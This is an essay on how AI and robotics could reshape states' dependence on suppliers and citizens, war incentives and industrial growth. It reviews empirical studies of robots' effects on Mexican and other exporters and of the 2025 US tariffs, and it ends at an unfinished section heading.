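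Nobody can store months of electricity at a reasonable price, so a country that relies on a neighbour's power would feel a cut-off within seconds. By contrast, a plant that already has its chips and robots can run them for years after a supplier stops selling, so an embargo slows its growth but leaves current output mostly intact. This slowdown does the most damage when the technology is improving quickly. Capacity at the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. At that pace, a country that had to wait five years for a grid connection would miss several such increases.

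Some of these delays come more from rules than from physical limits. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for grid connections worldwide. Better use of existing lines and more flexible contracts could let grids connect up to 1,600 GW of these in the near term. Spencer and Singh expect physical limits on data centres to ease after 2030 as manufacturers expand.

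Highly capable robots could shorten the wait further if they could build power lines, refineries and chip factories. They would still need an initial supply of magnets, chips and electricity, so states that already had these could expand before the others. A head start of a few years might then matter more than it does now, even though each bottleneck would end sooner.

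## The case that states which need fewer workers are a security danger

Governments depend on their own people as well as on foreign suppliers. They tax people's work and recruit them as soldiers and officials. People have leverage over their rulers because they are hard to replace. Those who see a security danger in automation argue that a government with machines to replace them could neglect or repress its people at home, and that fewer people could stop it from using force abroad.

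### Income without taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays (Drago and Laine, 2025), begins with why governments invest in people. People pay taxes, and their votes or threats of revolt affect whether rulers keep power. A government that taxes a broad economy earns more when its people become more productive, so it has a financial reason to build schools and roads and run reliable courts.

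Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $900 a year, or $36,000 in all, ignoring interest. If competition from machines cuts that raise to $300 a year, the state gets back only $3,600 and loses money. Parents may want the school as much as before, but Drago and Laine argue that the state would have lost its incentive to fund schools, even if people still preferred human teachers.

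Drago and Laine argue that AI could make other countries resemble rentier states, which live mainly from income such as oil revenue and little from taxing their people's work. Extracting oil takes a lot of capital, and the few people who control extraction can earn money without most of the population. Better schools therefore add little to the state's income, and people who contribute little to that income have little to bargain with. AI also takes immense capital, and Drago and Laine expect it to be controlled by AI companies, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. As machines replaced workers, governments would collect less in income tax and more from those companies. Governments would then lose their financial reason to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

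Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if AI companies and their customers came to provide as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells, and AI might replace them too. Oil also runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. They acknowledge that Norway is an exception. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people share in the revenue. They think other countries can also avoid the curse if they strengthen their democratic institutions and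 favour technology that makes people more productive over technology that replaces them. Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people, so the analogy needs testing against their records.

### How a state stops depending on its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve people's interests partly because of elections and partly because they could not function without people's cooperation. The importance of this cooperation is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without it. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states extended political rights and schooling partly because they needed taxes, motivated soldiers and educated workers. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. If they are right,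 the factory exports that made South Korea rich may also have helped make it democratic.

Police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders, and because they are recruited from the population, so the government risks losing their loyalty if it harms their families and neighbours. Machines would impose neither restraint, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law, and they would do so less if software drafted and interpreted it.

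This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because rival states do, because it costs less than civil servants and because it does not take bribes. Citizens might enjoy less crime and better services while losing the means to object. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than before but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

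A government could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state at a time when it no longer needed them. The government could threaten to stop the payments, and people would have little they could withhold to put pressure on it.

Drago and Laine mostly fear the rulers and owners who control the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that rulers might themselves lose control, because they come to rely on AI for advice they cannot check. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like theirs in which people slowly lose power, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI during that time. A war or a political backlash could interrupt that progress.

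### Population would count for less in war

Governments have also needed people to make weapons and to use them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that an economy automated by artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need no workers to build an arsenal and ever fewer soldiers to use it. AGI here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and Binder argues that it would also be able to run robots. A small state with automated industry could then have far more firepower than a much more populous state without it.

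Suppose an arms worker makes 100 drones a year and each state puts 2% of its people into arms factories. A state of 10 million people makes 20 million drones a year, and a state of 100 million makes 200 million. If the smaller state then needs only a twentieth as many workers per drone, it can make 400 million a year, provided it has the materials and energy.

Ageing states have a similar reason to automate their armies. Urbanski, a guest contributor to the Royal United Services Institute (a British defence think tank), argues that fighting machines are becoming a demographic necessity for China, Russia and Germany, according to the peace and conflict website Vision of Humanity. China's population may shrink by 250 million by 2050. Russia has had about 1.4 million soldiers killed or wounded in Ukraine, and too few Germans volunteer for the army to meet its NATO target of 260,000.

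A populous country's workers would attract fewer factories if it had little capital, and its recruits would add less to its defence. Drago and Laine expect its people to have few ways to improve their situation, because rich states could hardly pay a basic income to foreigners and would have less reason to admit immigrants whose work they no longer needed. People's prospects would then depend even more on where they were born.

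### Fewer people who can refuse

A leader who wants a war needs many people to go along with it. Arms workers can strike, conscripts can refuse to serve and officers can refuse to give orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, warned that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers or soldiers, whose consent has historically been one check on leaders.

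Drago and Laine think control of AI armies would be more centralised, because fewer people would have to agree before an army acted. Control could also be tighter, because software could set out who may give which orders. Centralised control might make a coup easier while tighter control might make it harder, and they do not know which effect would be larger.

Voters' fear of casualties restrains elected leaders too. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019), a political scientist's study of remotely piloted weapons, uses the theory that war is a form of bargaining. Wars are costly and most end in a settlement, so both sides would do better to agree on that settlement without fighting. They may fail to agree because they have different views of who would win, and each has a reason to bluff.

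Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and each now holds half. One has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, but would suffer losses worth 20. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40, less than the 50 it already has. If robots cut its losses to 5, fighting is worth 55, and the state gains by threatening war. The other state could avoid the war by giving up a little land, but when losses are lower, a smaller misjudgement of the odds can prevent a deal. If each side would suffer losses of 20, they can find a division that both prefer to fighting unless the challenger rates its own chances more than 40 percentage points higher than its opponent does. If each would suffer losses of 5, a difference of more than 10 points rules out a deal.

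Gartzke therefore expects automation to make the use of force more frequent, and sees early examples in American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen, which began with little domestic debate. Gartzke also expects wars to become longer and less decisive. A state that risks only machines shows its enemy little about how much it would sacrifice to win, so the enemy can keep refusing to give in. In 1993, 18 American deaths in Mogadishu helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia, but a state that loses machines can replace them. An enemy that finds no soldiers to attack may turn to civilians instead. On this view, automation moves casualties away from the battlefield, and fear of attacks at home might again restrain leaders.

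According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), existing research suggests that unmanned weapons might affect how readily leaders use lethal force, but the effect remains unclear.

### Capturing factories that run without people

For over a century, pay for labour has made up around 60% of American GDP. An invader can seize a rich country's buildings, but cannot easily make its engineers work well. Gartzke argues that advanced industry has made buying what other countries produce more attractive than conquering them. Some commentators on AI think automation would reverse this, because machines are easier to steal than people's work.

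Suppose a region produces goods worth $100 billion a year, after the cost of materials. When a foreign army occupies it, half the workers flee or refuse to cooperate, and output falls to $50 billion, of which $30 billion goes on wages. If the garrison costs $25 billion, the occupier loses $5 billion a year. If machines did all the work, output might stay at $100 billion. After $25 billion for the garrison and $15 billion for repairs, the occupier would gain $60 billion a year.

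However, the occupier would need to be able to run the machines. The owners might erase the software before they left, and the factories might need chips or magnets from countries that refused to sell them.

Gartzke adds a military reason to capture or destroy factories. A state that loses its robot army can refuse to surrender and build another, so the winner will be tempted to target the plants that make the robots, which may themselves employ only robots.

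It is less clear that armies would fight to hold large territories. Gartzke suggests that automation may reverse the modern decline in territorial war, but later argues that territory will matter less as military power comes to depend on factories. An attacker might still want land for its minerals or energy, though Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, which would weaken that motive.

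### An industrial explosion

If a lead in automated industry grew by itself, even a peaceful state could come to dominate the others. A lead could grow this way through what several researchers call an industrial explosion. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be available to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. But if robots did all the work, factories could make their own workforce. They could use most of their output to build more robots, power plants and factories, which would then do the same.

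Binder estimates how fast this could go from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one used. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy that makes all its own inputs. Applied to the American tables, the method gives these doubling times for physical output:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
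|---|---|
| Industry reinvests as much as it can | about 1 year |
| Same, allowing for construction time | well under 2 years |
| Industry reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Industry gives up fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |

By comparison, countries' output has recently doubled about every 30 years. The estimates assume no new technology and measure physical output instead of GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to mean what it does now. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow growth.

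Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. But investors would have strong reasons to build, since a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Binder argues that competition would make it hard for countries to refrain, because a country that banned the robots would end up with a much smaller industrial base than its rivals.

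In their conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide the explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for output that doubles every week, far faster than Binder's estimate, and the natural-resource limits on such growth. They also consider whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage, which could let one of them lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

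### Whether a lead would compound

If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times the output of its rival. Once both are growing at the same rate, though, it stays four times as large. For the ratio itself to widen, the larger economy has to grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could happen after AGI, because more output would pay for more machine workers and more research, and so raise the growth rate. It illustrates the idea with

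Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Growth at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The table uses invented values, with k at 0.05 and time in years.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6 |
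| 9 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11 |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 10, so it can hold only until land, energy or something else runs short. It also leaves out trade. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would grow like one large economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to keep outgrowing them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. The estimate works if American output relative to everyone else's, rather than the American share, grows eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

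The leading country would also have to manage without foreign suppliers, or pressure them into trading on its terms. Forethought thinks a leading country might accept a sudden break that temporarily cut every country's output to a third, if its own economy would soon recover, but finds a gradual separation more plausible.

Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An AI system in the United States might tell German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build more. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort by a government willing to give up the sales. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power, or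 a group of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states, might try to stop it. It describes its conclusions as speculative and lightly held.

### Which claims need nearly full automation

Of the ways automation could make states more dangerous, reducing their own casualties in war requires the least automation. A government can use remotely piloted aircraft while still relying on people to build them, fly them and pay for them through taxes. Ageing states could also make up for a shortage of recruits with machines that do only part of a soldier's work. In arms production, population would matter less with each job that machines took over, though a larger country that automated just as much would keep its advantage.

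Tax revenue from workers would also fall gradually. If pay fell from 60% of national income to 40%, a government would depend less on workers but still could not ignore them. Voters might also use their influence while they still had it to secure a share of the profits from automation.

Partial automation could even strengthen strikes. If a plant that once needed 1,000 workers now needs 20, and nobody else can do their jobs, those 20 can stop the whole plant, as a missing magnet can stop a car factory. A government would find it easier to pay or threaten 20 people than 1,000, but it could not ignore them. Strikes would lose all their force only if machines also did the last essential jobs, including repairs. Machines would likewise have to do every essential job before refusal to serve in an army lost all its force, or before a conqueror could run a captured factory without its workers.

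The industrial explosion needs machines that can do nearly everything involved in making more machines, from mining to construction. Binder considers current AI systems far from AGI. But a few tasks that only people could do would not stop the growth at once, because workers replaced by machines elsewhere could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks someone would probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

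## What robots have done so far to the location of production

Factories in rich countries have used robots on a large scale since the 1990s, long enough for economists to check whether suppliers in poorer countries lost work to the robots. They have studied Mexico most closely, because more than 80% of its exports go to the United States. American firms have long shipped parts to Mexican plants called maquiladoras, which assemble them and send the finished goods back. A programme begun in 1965 exempts these plants from tariffs on the parts. Maquiladoras employed 4% of Mexico's manufacturing workers in 1980 and 28% in 2002.

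The number of export factories per person in Mexico has fallen since the early 2000s. Robots could be one reason, but in 2001 the United States had a recession and China joined the WTO. To attribute any of the decline to robots, economists have to separate the effect of robots from the effects of the recession and Chinese competition.

### How economists measure exposure to foreign robots

No statistics record which Mexican workers compete with a robot in Ohio, so economists infer it from the industries in each region. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, assigns American robots to Mexican regions in roughly this way:

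Robots assigned to a region = new American robots in an industry × imports from Mexico as a share of American output × the region's share of Mexico's export workers in that industry

Suppose American carmakers install 40,000 robots, imports from Mexico equal 10% of American car output, and one Mexican region has 5% of the country's car-export workers. The formula assigns that region 200 robots (40,000 × 10% × 5%). If the region has 100,000 workers, its exposure from cars is 2 robots per thousand workers. Faber then adds the figures for its other industries. A region that only grows maize for sale within Mexico has no exposure. If employment then grows more slowly in exposed regions than in otherwise similar ones, robots are a likely cause.

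The causation could also run the other way. American carmakers might buy robots because workers in Mexico's car towns have become scarce. Faber addresses this with an instrumental variable, as Bastos and colleagues did in their trade study. Faber predicts American robot use from robot use in nine European countries, which reflects worldwide changes in the price and capabilities of robots. Those countries buy little from Mexico, so a labour shortage in a Mexican car town should hardly affect their robot use. Faber also adjusts for Chinese competition, the spread of computers and the tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement.

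Comparing exposed and unexposed regions shows only how they differ. If robots make American goods cheaper for everyone in Mexico, both kinds of region benefit, and the estimate leaves out that shared gain.

### Two studies of Mexico

Faber compared 1,805 commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) from 1990 to 2015. For each additional competing robot per thousand workers, the share of working-age people in private-sector jobs grew by 0.58 percentage points less per decade. At the average exposure of 0.30, it grew by 0.17 points less per decade, or 0.43 points less over 25 years. That is some 270,000 fewer jobs among about 62 million people of working age.

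Over the same period the employment share rose by about 6.5 points, so robots only slowed its growth. The whole effect comes from the years after 2000, which makes sense because American factories had few robots in the 1990s. Zones that later had high exposure were not already falling behind between 1970 and 1990, and the result holds when Faber excludes any single industry, including cars. Machine operators and people with only primary schooling lost the most. The working-age population also grew more slowly in exposed zones, perhaps because people left or stopped arriving. If so, the employment share understates the damage there.

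The national total of 270,000 is less certain than the difference between zones. Only 251 of the zones had any exposure, and the calculation of that total relies on the assumption that the rest neither gained nor lost.

Robots also appear to have reduced exports, though the evidence is weaker. Faber estimates that they lowered exports by about $1,600 per worker between 2004 and 2014 in a zone with average exposure. Exports per worker grew by about $8,200 over that period and would have grown by about $9,800 without the robots, so growth was roughly a sixth lower. (Faber divides by the actual growth and gets about 20%.) But the effect disappears when all zones are weighted equally, and it is no longer statistically significant when Faber compares only zones that had maquiladoras. The employment effect remains in both cases.

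Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, used tax records that show what each area of Mexico exported to the United States in 2004 and 2014. They found that one more American robot per thousand workers lowered growth in exports per worker by 6.7%. Exposure actually rose by only about half a robot per thousand workers, which implies a loss of about 3.3%. Exports per worker in a typical area roughly tripled over the decade. (The paper puts the growth at 110%, but its data are in log points, and 110 log points is a tripling.)

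Mexican exports of both parts and consumer goods fell. The fall in parts exports counts against the argument that automation raises demand for parts from low-wage countries. But Mexican areas imported more American raw materials and parts, perhaps because robots had made them cheaper.

Artuc and colleagues found no overall effect of American robots on wage employment. In manufacturing, gains in some areas offset losses in others. One more American robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.11% of the population in areas where robots could do an average share of the jobs (about 41%), and by 0.31% where they could do 82%. The same equation gives a gain where robots could do less than about 20% of the jobs, where firms may have responded to tougher competition by investing and hiring.

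### Why the two studies differ

The finding of no overall job loss is weak evidence that there was none. Artuc and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,000 local labour markets beyond the 1,400 or so in their data to detect an effect as large as the one they found for Mexico's own robots. The loss Faber reports could be hard to detect in such data.

The studies also measure exposure differently. Faber uses the location of maquiladora jobs in 1990, before robots mattered. Artuc and colleagues use each area's exports in 2004, when some of the plants most at risk may already have closed or moved. An area that had lost its assembly work by 2004 would look unexposed in that measure.

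A third difference is how much weight each place gets. Faber gives large cities more weight, while the main estimates of Artuc and colleagues weight all places equally. If the losses from robots were concentrated in a few big centres of electronics and car production, Faber's method would produce a large estimated loss and theirs a small one. Their estimates grow when they give more weight to areas that export more, but that result depends on the car industry.

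Both studies find that American robots held back Mexican exports, though exports still grew strongly. I trust the direction of this effect more than either estimate of its size. As Faber points out, the data cannot separate work that returned to the United States from Mexican factories that were never built.

### Other exporters, and firms in Europe

Studies of two other Latin American countries found similar effects. Stemmler applied a method like Faber's to Brazil and found that robots abroad reduced manufacturing employment there by cutting exports of final goods. Adriana Kugler and co-authors found that robots in the United States also hurt employment in Colombia.

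Evidence from Europe and cross-country data is more mixed. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik compared industries across countries and found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 3.5% more reshoring. They define reshoring as an increase in an industry's use of domestic inputs relative to foreign ones, which can happen without a factory moving. In Stapleton and Webb's study of Spanish manufacturers, firms that already bought from low-wage countries continued to do so after adopting robots, and some that had never done so began to. Overall, the value of imports from developing countries did not clearly change.

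Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023), in *North-South Trade*, tried to explain how both kinds of result could be true. They used customs records of exports by individual firms in Mexico, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay in 2001 and 2007. A textile exporter is exposed to robots in foreign textile mills, which compete with it, and in car and furniture factories, which buy textiles. They used American data on what each industry buys to measure these two kinds of exposure separately. Where an industry already had many robots, a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 0.4% lower exports from the same industry, and a 10% increase in robots among the industries that buy a product was associated with about 2.4% higher exports of it.

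Baur and colleagues conclude that Southern exporters probably gained overall, but their test cannot quite show this. Their estimate of the combined effect compares products within the same industry and destination. If robots in American textile mills reduced orders for all Mexican textiles equally, the comparison would miss that loss. The estimated loss within the same industry is also uncertain, because it becomes indistinguishable from zero when they include firms that entered or left a market. The data end in 2007, when factories had far fewer robots than they do now.

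If robots were bringing production home, firms in heavily automated industries should build less abroad. *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?* (de Nicola, Tan and Tang 2026), a World Bank paper, found the opposite in data on new foreign plants and offices in 65 countries from 2003 to 2021. In a simple comparison, 1% more robots in an industry at home was associated with 0.1% more investment abroad. The increase was about 0.8% in an instrumental-variable estimate, which tries to isolate the effect of robots. About 70% of the increase in the simple comparison came from more projects, and jobs per project did not change. The extra investment went mainly into factories, with no clear rise in sales offices or shops.

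This is good evidence against a wholesale retreat from foreign production, but weaker evidence about low-wage countries, because a German firm's new plant in the United States counts the same as one in Vietnam. The gap between 0.1% and 0.8% is also large, so the size of the effect depends heavily on whether the instrument is valid. In the countries that receive investment, industries with more robots attracted more foreign factories, though de Nicola and colleagues could not show that the robots were the cause.

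| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Faber | 1,805 zones in Mexico, 1990–2015 | Employment share 0.43 points lower at average exposure, about 270,000 jobs |
| Artuc and colleagues | About 1,400 areas in Mexico, 2004–2014 | 6.7% lower growth in exports per worker for each US robot per thousand workers; no overall effect on wage employment |
| Stemmler | Local labour markets in Brazil | Fewer manufacturing jobs, lower exports of final goods |
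| Kugler and co-authors | Labour markets in Colombia | Lower employment |
| Krenz and co-authors | Industries across countries | 3.5% more reshoring for each robot per thousand workers |
| Stapleton and Webb | Manufacturing firms in Spain | No clear change in the value of imports from developing countries |
| Baur and colleagues | Exporting firms in four Latin American countries, 2001 and 2007 | For 10% more robots abroad: about 0.4% lower exports in the same industry, 2.4% higher exports to industries that buy the product |
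| de Nicola and colleagues | Investment between 65 countries, 2003–2021 | Up to 0.8% more investment abroad for 1% more robots at home |

### Why American and European results point in different directions

Bastos and colleagues, whose sample was mostly European, found that robots were associated with higher imports from poorer countries. Faber notes that this increase disappeared when they looked at the United States alone. Because they used the same method, differences in method cannot fully explain why US and European results differ.

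One likely reason is that the suppliers sell different things. Mexico assembles cars and electronics for American firms, and American factories have installed the most robots in those industries, so a robot in Michigan can do the job that a Mexican plant was doing. Europe's factories buy from a wide range of countries, many of which sell them materials or parts that robots in Europe do not make. In the landed-cost example, Mexico is like the country that loses the $10 of assembly work, while many of Europe's suppliers are like the country that supplies the $60 of inputs.

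A positive average for Europe could also hide losses in some supplier countries. If robots in Germany reduced orders from a wiring plant in Tunisia but increased orders from Vietnam by more, the average might rise even though Tunisia had the same experience as Mexico. Regional studies of Europe's nearest low-wage suppliers, like those of Mexico, would show whether this has happened.

Studies of firms have a further problem, because a firm that adopts robots may take business from rivals that don't. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found in Spanish data that employment grew in firms that adopted robots and shrank in firms that did not. Imports could shift between firms in the same way. If an automated firm buys $2 million more in parts from Morocco while its shrinking rivals buy $2 million less, a study of the automated firm alone would show an increase in imports, even though Morocco's total sales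 had not changed.

The effect of robots on offshoring may also vary over time. According to Artuc and colleagues, De Backer and co-authors found no link between robots and purchases of foreign inputs over 2000–2014 as a whole, but found that offshoring grew more slowly between 2010 and 2014 where robot use grew faster, especially in labour-intensive industries. They also found no sign that multinationals were moving jobs or equipment home, which suggests that robots discouraged new offshoring before they reversed any existing offshoring.

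Krenz and co-authors found signs of reshoring in data that include Europe, so the difference between the continents is not clear-cut. But in one survey of several European countries, only about 4% of manufacturers had brought some production home between 2010 and 2012, and many more were still moving it abroad.

### Robots matter more when trade becomes risky

A firm may keep a foreign supplier that costs slightly more than a robot at home because moving production is expensive, but a tariff or a war can lead it to move. *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation* (Faber, Kilic and colleagues, 2025) tests whether robots make firms more likely to leave a foreign supplier when the supplier's country becomes less predictable.

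One study covered 19 industries in 18 developed countries between 2000 and 2014, excluding the years around the financial crisis. It measured each industry's exposure to uncertainty from how much the industry depended on each of 17 developing countries in 2000 and how much uncertainty rose in those countries. It also divided industries by how many of their jobs robots could do. In industries where robots could do many of the jobs, a typical rise in exposure (one standard deviation) reduced purchases from developing countries by about 10%. In the other industries, firms bought more from other developed countries and did not shift towards domestic inputs.

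This suggests that robots make it possible for firms to reshore when uncertainty gives them a reason to. But the automated industries did not buy more from domestic suppliers. Faber and colleagues think firms took over some of the work themselves. If so, a government that hopes reshoring will revive local parts makers may be disappointed.

Uncertainty can also come from a firm's own government. *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2024) models what happens when American trade policy becomes harder to predict. In the model, uncertainty affects automation in three ways. Firms buy more parts at home, which gives domestic producers a reason to install robots. Worried households save more, which lowers interest rates and makes robots cheaper to finance. But firms may postpone investment until they know what the tariffs will be. With the parameter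 values that Firooz and colleagues chose, the first two effects outweigh the third, so uncertainty increases automation.

In this model, low-skilled workers' unemployment rises and their wages fall, even though production returns to the home country. Robots fill some of the new vacancies, and the threat of automation weakens workers' position when they bargain over pay. Skilled workers, who run the robots, earn more.

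Firooz and colleagues then compared American industries, using a count of newspaper articles to measure uncertainty about trade policy. Suppose uncertainty doubles by this measure, and one industry imports inputs worth 10% of its output while another imports 20%. By their estimates, robot density would rise by about 44% more in the second industry, and its import share would fall by about 6% more, for example from 20% to 18.8%. The 44% figure is less dramatic than it looks because some of these industries had hardly any robots to begin with.

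The data cover only 12 to 15 industries, and Firooz and colleagues do not claim that trade uncertainty caused the changes. *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* (Firooz, Leduc and colleagues, 2025), a shorter article with data up to 2022, also reports that productivity rose more in the industries that relied most on imports, while employment changed about as much as elsewhere. Because the comparison is between industries, all of them could still have lost jobs. Other research has found that uncertainty about trade policy lowers investment and production in the economy as a whole.

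### What American factories did after the 2025 tariffs

Uncertainty about American trade policy reached a record in April 2025, when the government announced new tariffs on most of its trading partners. Companies responded by promising to invest more in the United States. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and Apple said it would spend $600 billion in the country over four years. The table compares such promises with rounded figures from the Census Bureau, the Federal Reserve and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

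| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Investment pledges listed by the White House | More than $9 trillion by the end of 2025 |
| Spending on factory construction | Peaked at about $240 billion a year in mid-2024, then fell during 2025 |
| Factory output | Rose by 1% to 2% in 2025 |
| Factory employment | Fell by less than 1% in 2025, to a little under 12.7 million |
| Goods imports | Rose by about 4% in 2025 |
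| China's share of goods imports | Fell from about 13% in 2024 to about 9% in 2025 |

The $9 trillion in pledges would pay for about 40 years of factory construction at $220 billion a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pledges also include data centres, purchases from suppliers and spending that companies had already planned, while the construction figures leave out machinery. But a manufacturing revival on the scale of the pledges should at least have stopped construction from falling.

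Surveys of intentions have been a poor guide before. In one survey after the COVID-19 pandemic began, about two-thirds of North American manufacturers said they were likely to bring production or purchasing back to the continent. Factory construction then tripled between 2021 and 2024, but much of the increase came from chip and battery plants that had federal subsidies and were under way before the 2025 tariffs.

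One year is also too short to judge the tariffs. A large factory takes two years or more to build, so most plants that companies announced in 2025 could not have produced anything by the end of that year. Importers rushed goods into the country early in the year to beat the tariffs, which inflated the import total. Complete figures for 2026 will not exist until 2027. The orders that Reuters traced back to China in September 2026 came from Vietnam and India, and their return brought no work to American factories.

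### How much was due to machines and how much to policy

The changes in US imports in 2025 look more like the effect of tariffs than of cheaper robots. Imports from China fell by about $130 billion, while imports from Vietnam and Taiwan rose sharply, as expected if tariffs were moving imports from countries with high tariffs to countries with lower ones. If cheaper robots had been the main force, imports should have fallen most in the industries that robots suit best, whichever low-wage country the goods came from. Demand for AI servers explains much of Taiwan's increase, but robots in the United States explain neither the fall in imports from China nor the increases from Vietnam and Taiwan.

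Robot installations support the same conclusion. American factories installed 38,500 robots in 2025, about 4,000 more than the year before. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each robot in the United States reduced local employment by about six workers. At that rate, the 4,000 extra robots could do the work of roughly 25,000 people. American factories produce about $500,000 of goods per worker, so making $130 billion of Chinese goods at home would have taken about 260,000 workers. Even if all the extra robots had been used to replace Chinese imports, they could have done only about a tenth of that work.

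Policy therefore explains most of the movement in 2025, as it does the earlier boom in subsidised chip and battery plants. Robots probably influenced which products firms considered making at home, since an automated plant needs less protection from imports. This agrees with Faber and colleagues' finding that firms left risky suppliers mainly in industries where robots could do the work.

Tariffs can also discourage automation at home. Most robots in American factories are imported, as are many of the parts the factories use. Suppose half of the home plant's $60 of inputs are imported, and a 20% tariff applies to them but not to the finished product. The home plant's cost rises by $6, from $77 to $83, and the $82 handmade import is cheaper again. A tariff on steel or components can drive out the assembly work that another tariff was meant to attract.

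The effect of robots alone is slower and harder to notice. Faber's estimates imply that each robot installed in the United States reduced employment in Mexico by slightly more than one job. If that ratio still held, the robots installed in 2025 would reduce it by about 44,000 jobs, or fewer if some replaced old machines. Mexico's export plants employed about 2 million people between 2007 and 2015, so this would be a loss of around 2% a year. Growing American demand could hide a loss of that size for a long time, as it did in the years Faber studied.

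## How much factory work machines can take over, and at what cost

Robots have changed trade slowly, partly because they still do only some factory work. A car plant with 1,000 robots also employs 3,000 to 5,000 people, according to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026). If machines could do the rest of that work cheaply, the past 30 years would be a poor basis for predicting how automation will change trade over the next 30.

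### What robots do well and what they find hard

Industrial robots do best when the same rigid part arrives in the same place every time. A welding robot follows one path along a car body thousands of times a week, and other machines repeatedly place chips on flat boards or lift metal sheets into a press. Engineers work out the movement once, and the robot needs to sense very little. Carmakers, electronics firms and metalworkers therefore buy most robots. Food makers buy them less steadily. Their installations in China rose by 86% in 2024 and fell by 37% in 2025, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026).

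Soft materials change shape when a robot grips them. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, who manages the Chinese sewing-automation company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu. Too much force deforms it, and too little lets it slip. A cable bends differently each time, so the robot has to see where the end is and feel whether the plug has gone in. Fang and colleagues estimate that assembling a smartphone takes 70 to 80 steps, and that people do 50 to 55 of them. The manual steps include threading flat cables into connectors, placing rubber gaskets and fitting soft batteries.

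Automated assembly lines are also slow to adapt to new products. A new phone model can require four to eight weeks of rearranging, programming and testing, while a person can often learn a new step in a day.

A robot must also succeed almost every time. Suppose a line has 50 stations and starts 120 products an hour. If each station succeeds 99% of the time, only 60.5% of products get through without a fault (0.99^50), and the line stops about 47 times an hour. At 99.9% it stops about six times an hour, and at 99.99% about once every 100 minutes. The difference between 99% and 99.99% determines whether people have to stand beside the line. As long as some do, the factory still needs shift managers, a canteen and a town nearby.

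### An hourly cost for a robot

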